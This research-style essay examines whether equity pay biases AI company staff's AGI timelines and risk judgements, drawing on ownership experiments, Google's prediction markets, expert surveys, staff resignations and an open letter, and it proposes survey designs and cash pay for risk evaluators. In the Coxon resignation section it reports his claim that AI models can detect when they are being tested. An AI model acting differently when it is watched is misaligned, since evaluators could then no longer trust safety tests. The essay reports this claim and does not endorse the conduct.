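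Wishful betting can still mislead people who watch the bets. In two later trading experiments, individual traders' wishful bets led to mistaken beliefs across a whole market, presumably because traders took each other's bets as a sign of knowledge. Staff at an AI company may likewise assume that a respected colleague who declines to sell at a tender offer knows something, but the colleague might just enjoy the gamble or want to defer taxes.

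### Owners overreact to good and bad news

Staff at AI companies hold their equity for years and see news about it almost every day. *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2019) studied how people learn about something they already own. Online participants chose three of six assets to buy, all of which looked identical at the start. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising in price each round, which the participants didn't know. They watched the prices for 15 rounds and estimated the chance for all six assets in every round. They could earn a $1 bonus if a randomly chosen estimate was close to the truth.

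Ownership made people overreact to both large gains and losses. When an asset had gained more than 20%, participants rated its chance of rising 5.2 percentage points higher if they owned it than if they didn't. When an asset had lost money, owners rated that chance 1.9 points lower than non-owners did. For assets with small gains, ownership made no clear difference. The analysis covers 410 people and leaves out another 188 whose answers didn't follow the prices closely enough to show that they had understood the task. Including them gives the same pattern with more noise.

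Wishful thinking can't explain this result, because it would make owners more hopeful after losses too. The likely cause is that people paid more attention to their own assets and read too much into the latest price changes. Another group, asked only about assets they did not own, also overreacted to news about those assets. In the published version of the study, Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) report that people's estimates for assets they did not own were close to what probability theory implies.

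If this carries over to AI companies, equity would make timelines less stable without always making them shorter. A researcher with a large stake might overreact to model releases, bringing their AGI date forward after an impressive one and pushing it back after a disappointing one. Someone who interviewed staff only during a boom could easily mistake this overreaction for a permanent bias towards early dates.

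The two experiments probably got different results because their participants had different evidence. Participants who were rating assets could count how often each one had risen, which left little room for wishful thinking. Mayraz's students had to interpret price charts, and they didn't learn what they had earned until after the last one. AI researchers get frequent news, like the asset owners, but the evidence from a new model about the date of AGI is at least as open to interpretation as a price chart.

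*Three Essays on Financial Decision-Making* (Hirshman, 2020) presents a later version of the same research, in which owners overreacted even when the experimenters had chosen their assets. It also shows that when participants can trade, those who react strongly to bad news tend to sell and no longer count as owners. The remaining owners therefore seem to ignore bad news, even if owning the assets hasn't changed how anyone thinks. After accounting for who had sold, the researchers again found overreaction in both directions.

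Comparing AI staff who kept their equity with those who sold it would have the same flaw, because doubters are more likely to sell. The lock-up at Anthropic limits this sorting until the annual results. A survey during the lock-up that compared people's timelines with the size of their holdings would be easier to interpret than a later one.

AI researchers choose their employers, and choosing an investment may affect people differently from receiving one. Krusper (2022) compared participants who chose some of their investments with others who had no choice. Those who chose responded less to later price changes, whether good or bad. Someone who joined a frontier company because they expected AGI soon might likewise be slower to change their mind in either direction than the asset experiment suggests.

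These experiments lasted an hour or less and involved small sums. A field experiment in England gave members of a national sample substantial amounts to invest over six weeks. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020), investing in stocks moved people to the right politically on questions such as personal responsibility and whether people deserve what they earn. But the abstract describes a change in values, which can happen without any change in a person's forecasts.

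### Google's staff bet on Google

From 2005 to 2007, Google ran internal prediction markets, in which staff bet play money on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use Gmail. A bet that paid one unit if the event happened might trade at 0.6, which implied a 60% chance. At the end of each quarter, Google converted the play money into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or between $25 and $100 for each active trader.

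Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, analysed bets by 1,463 employees in Google's internal prediction markets. Outcomes that would be good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. The error was much larger in markets with two possible outcomes, where the better outcome for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true only about 20% of the time, counting each trade equally. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

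All of this optimism in Google's prediction markets concerned things its staff could influence, such as product quality, office openings and deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) reanalyzed the data in *Corporate Prediction Markets* and found the optimism mainly in markets on whether projects would finish on schedule. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than other traders to bet on its success. Markets on outside events showed no such optimism. At a frontier AI company, a forecast of when AGI will arrive is partly a forecast of when the company's own project will succeed, so it resembles the questions on which Google's staff did worst.

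Equity probably wasn't the main reason for the Google traders' optimism. New recruits were the most optimistic, even though Google's stock grants had become smaller as the company grew. Long-serving engineers at headquarters, who had probably received larger grants, were less optimistic than other traders and made more money trading. Most of the recruits had come straight from university, and they may have mistaken ambitious targets for realistic forecasts. Some staff may also have bet on their own projects to impress their managers.

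Day-to-day changes in the bets are better evidence of a link with the stock. After a day on which Google's shares rose by 2%, a fairly typical movement, the overpricing of good outcomes increased by 4.4 points (3 to 4 points in the 2013 analysis). The effect was gone within about two days. If the shares had risen because of real news about Google's prospects, staff should have stayed more optimistic for longer, so a brief change in mood is the more likely cause.

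In *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found similar swings elsewhere in Google's records between 2004 and 2008. On days when the shares rose, staff were slightly more satisfied with their jobs, worked slightly less, and gave job applicants lower marks. Mood and many kinds of behaviour changed more among people with larger stock grants. These people reacted more strongly than their colleagues to Google's share price but not to the market as a whole, which suggests that the stock itself mattered.

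Google hadn't awarded the grants at random, though, so the people who received the most stock may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The changes in mood were also tiny. For an employee with an average grant, a typical rise in the share price increased job satisfaction by a hundredth of a standard deviation. Google discouraged staff from dwelling on the share price and, according to public statements, fined anyone caught checking it the value of one share. Reactions might be stronger at a company where everyone has just become rich on paper.

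Anthropic's shares fell by 9% on their second day of trading, more than four times Google's typical daily movement. Surveying its staff about their timelines that week could have produced different answers on Thursday and Friday for no good reason. Researchers who want to measure the effect of equity should therefore survey people on many days and record the share price each time.

Google's traders became better forecasters with practice. By the end of the period the optimism had essentially disappeared, because experienced traders made money by betting against it and the worst forecasters stopped taking part. Koch Industries, an industrial conglomerate, had almost no such bias in its prediction markets. Its traders were a small, hand-picked group who placed 220 trades each on average, mostly on outcomes they couldn't control, such as commodity prices and elections.

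AI researchers get no comparable practice on AGI. At Google, someone who bet that a project would finish by June knew by July whether they were right. A researcher who says that AGI will arrive by 2035 may have to wait nine years to find out, and will have sold most of their shares by then. They could practise on shorter-term questions, such as which tests next year's models will pass, but they could predict the results very well and still be wrong about how those results relate to AGI.

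### Retirement savings and drug trials

American employees often choose how much of their retirement savings to put into their employer's stock. The economist Shlomo Benartzi found in 2001 that they put in much more at companies whose shares had done well over the previous ten years. Their choices didn't predict how the shares would do afterwards. The employees seem to have expected past success to continue, like the owners in the asset experiment, who read too much into recent prices.

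The pattern shows optimism leading people to buy company stock, rather than stock ownership making them optimistic, but the two could reinforce each other. An AI researcher whose shares have risen tenfold may expect the company to keep succeeding and decide not to sell, which leaves them with an even larger stake in being right.

The best-known evidence on money and expert conclusions comes from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. The standard checks for flaws in a study's methods couldn't explain the difference.

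Researcher bias is only one possible reason a drug trial might favour its sponsor. A manufacturer can test its drug against a weak competitor, measure the outcome most likely to improve, or decline to publish a disappointing trial. These choices can favour the sponsor even if every scientist reports the findings honestly. Manufacturers may also mainly fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

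This is more like an AI company's control over what its staff can publish than like the effect of equity on their beliefs. If a company released every result that showed rapid progress and held back the failures, outsiders would expect AGI too soon. Its own researchers, who had seen both, might still have sensible timelines. Paying them in cash instead of equity wouldn't correct the public record.

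### When the profitable outcome is also frightening

In most of these studies, people had no reason to fear the outcome that paid them, such as a farmer selling wheat at a high price. Many safety researchers, however, think that AGI could make them rich but could also kill them.

Experimenters have tested how fear affects judgement by asking volunteers to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or lose them money. In every experiment, the volunteers were worse at recognising the patterns linked to a shock or loss, especially when the patterns were harder to make out. The effect disappeared when a pattern could win them money instead, which suggests that fear distorts perception more readily than hope of gain does. This raises a doubt about the theory that equity shortens timelines. If safety researchers are prone to wishful thinking, they might wish above all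 for more time, and so expect AGI later.

Fear and equity can act on the same person at once. Mayraz's theory can describe this, because it makes each outcome seem more likely the better it would be for the person. When there are only two outcomes, this amounts to multiplying the odds. Suppose that a researcher with no feelings either way would give AGI by 2030 a 35% chance, which is odds of 35 to 65, or about 0.54. Suppose also that equity multiplies these odds by 1.24 and fear divides them by 1.5:

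- equity without fear: 0.54 × 1.24 ≈ 0.67, or a 40% chance
- fear without equity: 0.54 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.36, or a 26% chance
- both: 0.54 × 1.24 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.44, or a 31% chance

The cash-paid twin has the same fear but no equity, and forecasts 26% where the researcher forecasts 31%, so equity has biased the researcher by about 4 points. Yet the researcher is closer to the 35% that both would give if they were indifferent. In this example, paying the researcher in cash would remove a real bias but make the forecast worse. The two multipliers are invented, and a weaker fear would reverse the result.

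The calculation assumes that a frightened shareholder can be wrong only about the date. The volunteers in the shock experiments failed to see the sign that a shock might come, rather than misjudging when it would. For a safety researcher, the closest equivalent would be concluding that a model had passed an ambiguous safety test. This would ease the fear and leave the prospect of wealth intact, whereas believing that AGI was ten years further away would ease the fear but sacrifice the money.

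Safety researchers have some protection the volunteers lacked. Their job is to look for signs of danger, and colleagues respect them for finding one. The volunteers faced their threat alone, for a few minutes, with nobody to check their answers. None of these experiments shows how people judge a danger they have studied for years and discuss at work every day.

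## What AI researchers' own forecasts and resignations show

If equity shortens timelines, people who work for AI companies should expect AGI sooner than similar experts who work elsewhere. Two recent survey projects allow a rough check, although neither was designed to measure the effect of equity or reports what its respondents own. There are also a few people who gave up equity or said things in public that might have lowered its value.

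### Forecasts by employer

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of experts about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts who answered included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute rewards accurate forecasts on questions that will have a clear answer, which gives the experts a reason to report what they really think.

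The industry group's forecasts did not stand out. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on the 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. They say this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI companies' employees are more optimistic about fast progress.

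The panel's forecasts are weaker evidence about equity. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. When the panel estimated the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%. With that much spread, a comparison between two groups of 76 would reliably detect a difference only if it were about 7 percentage points or more. For a comparison between those 20 people and everyone else, the difference would have to be nearly 10 points. In the earlier example of the cash-paid twin, equity moved the researcher's private forecast by 5 points, which is probably too small for either comparison to detect.

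Staff at the leading companies were also harder to recruit. They made up 18% of the people the institute invited but 8% of those who answered. The institute gave their answers extra weight in its averages, but weighting can't reveal the views of people who never replied.

A second survey had the same difficulty. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), and 147 finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. It paid $100 an hour, which is unlikely to attract a researcher with $10 million of stock. The final sample included 27 people from the AI industry, and the main results combine them with 25 AI policy researchers.

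This combined group expected about the same pace of progress as the economists. "Rapid" progress meant AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the middle half of the group put its probability between 5% and 20%. For the economists, the range was 7% to 20%. The groups disagreed more about the effects of such AI. If progress is rapid, the median AI expert expected the American economy to be growing by 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, and the median economist expected 3.5%. Faster growth would presumably benefit AI companies' shareholders, so financial interest might have biased the AI experts' growth forecasts. But nearly half of the group worked in policy, and the gap could also arise because people who think AI will transform the economy are more likely to work on it.

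*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises the eighth survey of the institute's panel, which gave dates for AGI. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey's strict definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The table also includes an older survey by Katja Grace and others, which Karger and colleagues cite.

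| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and others | Published in 2024 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI outperforms people at all tasks: median 2047 |
| Murphy and colleagues | From June 2025 | Experts on the panel | Rapid progress by 2030: 23% on average |
| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 economists | Rapid progress by 2030: 14.0% on average |
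| Karger and colleagues | October 2025 to February 2026 | 38 superforecasters | Rapid progress by 2030: 12.6% on average |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | Experts on the panel | AGI, if it comes before 2100: median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100: median 2047 |

The dates in the last two rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a typical expert thought AGI was about 40% likely by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The institute didn't split these dates by employer.

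The "rapid" figures also have a known flaw. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that respondents had to fit all their views into three scenarios. The question also asked what the panel would say in 2030, which can differ from what the respondent thinks will happen. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed how it reported the result after critics raised the problem.

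Outsiders' forecasts are a useful comparison, but they may be inaccurate. In the eighth survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated how far AI would get by 2025. If company staff turn out to have shorter timelines than academics, they might simply be better informed.

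Equity also cannot explain why timelines have become so much shorter in general, though it may have a further effect on AI companies' staff. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five types of expert and found that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years, including groups with no stake in an AI company.

The companies' leaders clearly did expect AGI sooner than the panel. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was five to ten years away. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that people make some of the grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing".

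Hassabis, whose company pays its staff in Alphabet stock, gave the latest dates of the three, which fits the equity theory. But Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and his date was years earlier than Hassabis's. Three executives are far too few to test the theory, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to run a company trying to build it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's dates

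When a researcher's financial stake changes, their earlier forecasts can serve as a comparison for their later ones. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, is the obvious candidate because he has published forecasts for years. He once expected AGI around 2050, but by 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he had moved that to around 2030. In a written debate on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, he gave 2027 as his median for AI that could do almost any remote job.

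His timeline shortened while he was earning equity, as motivated reasoning would predict. But it had shortened by far more before he had any. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out while he was at OpenAI, and people with no stake were shortening their timelines then as well.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and believed for some weeks that he had lost his equity. In June he told The New York Times that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2027, the same date he had given earlier. A forecast made in early May, when he thought the equity was gone, would have been a better test of whether it influenced his timeline. By June, OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's units, so he again owned a valuable stake.

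He then moved his forecast later. His median was 2028 when he and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In November 2025 he said it was around 2030, because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation was climbing steeply at the time. If he still had his equity, he was lengthening his timeline as his stake gained value, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. But he may have sold some of it, and he also had a new professional interest, since he was running a nonprofit known for warning that AGI could come soon.

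Thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Kokotajlo published more probabilities in July 2026, about how wisely people will handle advanced AI. He became more hopeful about this after reading a letter by AI company staff. These probabilities don't give a date for AGI, so they add nothing to the series.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, announced on September 8, 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and was not on the safety staff. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding that this was "not a marketing stunt".

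Axios reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its equity starts to vest after six, so he forfeited his entire grant by leaving. On an ordinary four-year schedule, an eighth of it would have vested in November, the month Anthropic went public.

People don't usually give up that much money for a belief they don't hold, so the resignation is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that his beliefs were unbiased, because motivated reasoning can produce sincere beliefs. He formed his views during three years in which both employers paid him partly in equity.

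He also still owned equity in OpenAI. If he spent about two years and eight months there, up to two thirds of a four-year grant could have vested, and that share could easily have been worth more than anything he gave up at Anthropic. His posts criticised OpenAI as harshly as Anthropic. That could have lowered the value of his OpenAI units if investors took the posts as a sign of coming regulation, or raised it if they took them as evidence that the technology was powerful.

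Coxon signed the July letter about pacing AI development while he still stood to receive his Anthropic stock. The letter is much milder than his posts, so he may have felt freer to speak once he had left, or he may have become more worried over the summer. He told Axios that AI models can now detect when people are testing them, and that this, together with the competitive pressure, was his breaking point. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would.

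None of this gives a specific timeline. "Could kill us all by the end of the decade" implies some chance of extremely capable AI before 2030, but that chance might be 5% or 90%. Testing whether equity had affected Coxon's timeline would require his private estimates from August and October.

Resignations are a poor sample of what staff think. Suppose that 100 researchers leave AI companies in a year, 10 out of fear and 90 for other reasons. If five of the first group and two of the second explain themselves in public, then five of the seven public resignations are warnings, although fear accounts for only a tenth of the departures. Some public resignations also reach far more readers than others. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the views of Coxon's thread at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike got for his resignation from OpenAI. A researcher who decides that AGI is decades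 away can just take another job, and few announce, as Andrew Ho did, that their old employer is overvalued.

Sceptics had an answer to Coxon's remark about marketing. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that AI companies have themselves drawn attention to the threat their technology poses, which sceptics see as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. A warning can have that effect whatever its author intends. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Coxon's lost grant is a reason to believe him about his motives, but it doesn't show how investors interpreted what he said.

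### Evan Hubinger's reply

Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

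Unlike Coxon, Hubinger is a safety researcher, and he kept his job. According to paddo, he gave a figure for "this decade", which would mean by 2030. Hubinger's own statement covers the years up to 2036, which is six years longer.

Even the correct version leaves his timeline wide open. If AI could cause extinction only after AGI arrives, then

P(extinction by 2036) = P(AGI by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, given AGI by 2036)

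Hubinger's post is consistent with either a fairly long AGI timeline or a short one. Someone who thinks AGI would have a 50% chance of being fatal reaches a total risk of 10% with a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, while someone who puts the danger at 12.5% reaches the same total with an 80% chance of AGI by then.

It is unclear whether Hubinger's claim that AI might kill everyone went against his financial interest, since it also implies that Anthropic's technology is extraordinarily powerful. His remark about having no plan is harder to read as advertising. Prospective investors don't want to hear from a senior researcher that a company isn't on track to control its main product, and Hubinger said this about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing.

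But he seems to have risked little at work. Amodei soon said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then, as paddo notes, published a plan to keep building. At Anthropic, saying that AI may be catastrophic is close to the official position. Hubinger had also held such views since long before he joined the company. In 2019 he was lead author on a well-known paper about how AI systems might come to pursue goals their designers never intended. His equity therefore didn't create the worry. It could still have influenced his timeline, but he didn't give one.

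### The letter asking for a way to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of a few paragraphs, appeared on July 28, 2026. It says the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and warns that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

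The letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down later, though news reports often shortened this to a call for a slowdown. thezvi credits the letter's success partly to that distinction. A person could sign without believing that AI was already moving too fast. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who signed, wrote that he did not yet consider the pace dangerous but thought it could become so within a couple of years.

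akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list of signatories on the first day. It had 1,134 entries, of which 867 were named and 267 anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 when Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on it the next day, and Willison (2026) later gave 1,324. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and many of the best-known safety researchers at all the large companies.

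thezvi also quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with each company's staff numbers on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Staff equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | A stake in one AI company |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | A stake in one AI company |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Alphabet stock |

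Google DeepMind had the lowest share of signatories, though it should have had the highest if staff expected the letter to hurt share prices and if equity kept people quiet. Its true share may be even lower, because the list gives the employer only as "Google" and includes people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

This counts against the theory that equity silences people, but the comparison has too many other explanations to refute it. Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI, and its chief executive signed. Sceptics can also argue from the same figures that the people with the most to gain from talk of powerful AI were the keenest to sign, since shareholders would want investors to hear that their company may soon automate its own research.

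Signing carried very little risk in any case, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had also discussed the need to slow AI development. The 267 people who withheld their names evidently still saw some risk, although it could have come from colleagues, future employers or strangers online.

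The letter gives no date for AGI. Only 70 of the people on the first day's list added a public comment, and a few of those comments mention timing. The clearest forecast came from Michael Tontchev, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, a company that earns most of its money from advertising. He expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, plausible within two years. Wolfe was describing other people's opinions, and "plausible" could mean almost any probability.

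Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than any of these companies, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately vague but thought this was the right choice, because a blunter text would have drawn fewer signatures. The vagueness was politically effective, but it makes a signature very weak evidence of what the signer believes, since people with quite different timelines could all accept the same text.

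### A survey that could find an effect

None of these cases includes a series of dated, private forecasts from people whose financial stakes changed at a known time. Anthropic's lock-up offers a chance to collect one. A researcher could ask Anthropic staff in confidence for their probability of AGI by the end of 2030, several times before and several times after a date on which they may sell shares. Google DeepMind staff would answer the same questions on the same days. They can already sell their stock soon after it vests, so nothing changes for them on that date, and any shift in their forecasts should reflect news about AI that both groups have seen.

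The estimate is the change at Anthropic minus the change at Google DeepMind. Suppose that the average forecast at Anthropic falls from 45% to 40%, and at Google DeepMind from 38% to 36%:

(40 − 45) − (36 − 38) = −5 + 2 = −3 percentage points

Being free to sell would then have lowered forecasts at Anthropic by 3 points. Anthropic may have hired people who already had shorter timelines, but the subtraction removes that difference, which is a great advantage over the existing surveys.

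The calculation must include everyone who was allowed to sell, even those who didn't, because doubters are more likely to sell. If 60% of staff sold and being allowed to sell didn't affect the rest, the 3 points would correspond to an average of 5 points per seller (3 ÷ 0.6).

A tender offer or the end of a lock-up is a better date to study than vesting because people can then reduce their stake. A researcher who expects to stay already gains and loses with the share price before the stock vests, so a forecast that changed on the vesting date would more likely reflect the freedom to leave. At Anthropic, the next suitable date is the 35% release after the annual results, so the first surveys would have to take place before then. Even someone who sells all they are allowed to will keep more than half their stake, so the study should continue through the later releases.

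The financial results might themselves change people's views about AI. Anthropic's newest recruits are a useful comparison because they see the same results and unreleased models as their colleagues but have no vested stock to sell. If long-serving staff lengthen their timelines and new recruits don't, the results are a less likely explanation. Google DeepMind is a useful but imperfect check, since Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and a big model launch at either company could shift one group's timelines more than the other's. Several surveys before the release would show whether the two groups' timelines normally move together.

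Such a study would need far more people than the existing panels have. If individual answers typically shift by 10 points between surveys, reliably detecting a 3-point effect takes about 175 people at each company. The Forecasting Research Institute has shown that experts will keep answering, since 264 experts and superforecasters completed both its first survey and its eighth, nine months later. But its first three surveys had only 20 respondents from five leading companies combined. The study would also have to keep surveying people who resigned, so that the loss of doubters didn't distort the average.

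To separate what people believe from what they say, the researcher could also tell a random half of the participants that their forecasts would appear under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. If the named group consistently gave shorter timelines, staff would be publicly stating shorter timelines than they believe. The same questionnaire could ask how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, because equity might distort people's views of the danger more than their views of when AGI will arrive.

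## Cash pay, divestment, donation pledges and disclosure

Nobody will know how much equity changes safety researchers' timelines until somebody runs such a survey, but AI companies could reduce the conflict of interest as a precaution. Cash pay and divestment remove the stake, so they could affect what researchers believe as well as what they say. Donation pledges change who will receive the money, and disclosure only makes the stake known to listeners.

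### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed on the forum LessWrong that AI companies use cash rather than equity to pay their risk evaluators, the people who help decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Companies were paying them largely in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Evaluators therefore stood to lose a lot of money by warning that a model was unsafe.

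Scholl was more worried about judgements of danger than about AGI dates, but cash pay would remove the same financial motive in both cases. Each evaluator would be in the position of the cash-paid researcher in the earlier comparison. If equity had been biasing their timeline, both the timeline they believe and the one they state should become more accurate. Colleagues would still own stock, though, so an evaluator with an unpopular view might keep quiet around them.

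Some commenters thought replacing equity with cash would cost too much. One put the pay of a mid-level engineer or researcher at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand people would take roughly $600 million a year. Another pointed out that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. Pay has risen since, but the second commenter's point still holds. OpenAI's average stock award for 2025 was about $1.5 million, so replacing it with cash for 100 evaluators would cost $150 million a year. OpenAI raised about 800 times that amount in its March 2026 funding round. Replacing it for all 4,000 employees would cost $6 billion a year.

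The evaluators might object to cash-only pay more than the company would, because they would miss out on any rise in the share price. Many Anthropic employees' stock has risen more than tenfold, so a good candidate might reasonably refuse a cash-only job or ask for much more cash.

Cash-only pay would also appeal more to people who expect AGI later, which would change who applied. The team's average timeline might then lengthen for reasons unrelated to the evidence, even if each evaluator's judgement became less biased.

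A company that denies equity to evaluators has to decide who counts as an evaluator. Executives own far more stock than the people who run the tests and can overrule them. One commenter would have preferred that no technical, policy or strategy staff hold equity, so that many people could look for danger without a financial reason to miss it, but conceded that this might be too expensive. A rule that covered only evaluators would make it harder to move between teams. An engineer who became an evaluator after three years would already hold three years of stock, so the company would need a rule about selling it.

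### Whether a warning should cost its author money

One commenter favoured paying evaluators in cash but passed on the best objection they had heard. It was that colleagues have reason to take a warning seriously when it comes from an evaluator who owns stock, because that evaluator loses money along with everyone else by recommending a delayed release. Colleagues may also feel more loyalty to an evaluator paid on the same terms as they are than to one who seems to belong to a rival "AI safety" faction.

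Another participant rejected the objection, arguing that the evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should then follow rules it had set in advance. In this view, it shouldn't matter how loyal the evaluator seemed or how much money the warning cost them. The first commenter agreed in principle but didn't expect AI companies to work that way.

In an invented example, a company builds 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash flags 9 of the dangerous models and mistakenly flags 18 of the safe ones. An evaluator paid in equity is more reluctant to raise the alarm, and flags 6 dangerous models and 6 safe ones.

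| Evaluator's pay | Alarms | Alarms that are correct | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 27 | 9 (33%) | 1 |
| Equity | 12 | 6 (50%) | 4 |

Equity makes each alarm more believable and avoids 12 false alarms, but it lets three more dangerous models through. If the company acts on every alarm, equity is better only if missing a dangerous model is less than four times as bad as a false alarm (12 ÷ 3), which is surely untrue when the model might cause a catastrophe.

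The result changes if the company ignores any alarm that is less than 50% likely to be correct. The evaluator paid in cash then stops no dangerous models, and the one paid in equity stops six. So the objection is strongest at a company that doesn't listen to its evaluators, and paying them in stock seems a poor way to fix that.

Outsiders may not notice the financial cost of a warning. In a later discussion on the same forum, a commenter argued that shared losses might persuade colleagues, but that people outside the company can't easily tell what is good for its share price. Many already assume that talk of extinction is good for business. Jacob Coxon forfeited a whole grant of Anthropic stock by resigning, and even he didn't convince the sceptics.

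### Prizes and equity that pays only if AI turns out well

Some replies to Scholl suggested other ways to pay evaluators. One proposed paying them nothing until they had proved a danger was real, then giving them a huge prize. This would exclude people without other income, as another commenter noted, and leave evaluators short of cash and so easier to influence. It would also replace a motive to miss dangers with a motive to find them. For example, if the prize rewarded proof that a model was close to automating AI research, the evaluator would profit from a short timeline.

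Another commenter proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI was safely and massively improving the world. Owners of ordinary equity, by contrast, can sell before anyone knows how AI has turned out.

Suppose a researcher has a windfall grant worth $10 million if AI turns out well, and that there is a 30% chance it does. The grant's expected value is $3 million. If a two-year pause raised the chance to 35%, the expected value would rise to $3.5 million, or about $3.2 million after discounting by 5% a year for the delay. This researcher would gain from supporting the pause, whereas the researcher in the earlier example would lose half of their $2 million in ordinary stock.

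This grant would weaken the motive to favour early dates, because it pays the same amount whether AI turns out well in 2030 or 2045, although later payment is worth less to its owner. But it would give its owner a new motive to believe that AI will turn out well, which could bias estimates of danger. Somebody would have to decide when the world had improved enough, and the company's managers would be a poor choice. A panel of outsiders might decide instead, if staff were willing to let most of their pay depend on a decision that could be decades away.

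### Joe Carlsmith accepts equity "for now"

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that technology built by companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if its competitors did not. His equity would matter most in that decision, because dropping out would probably destroy much of the stock's value.

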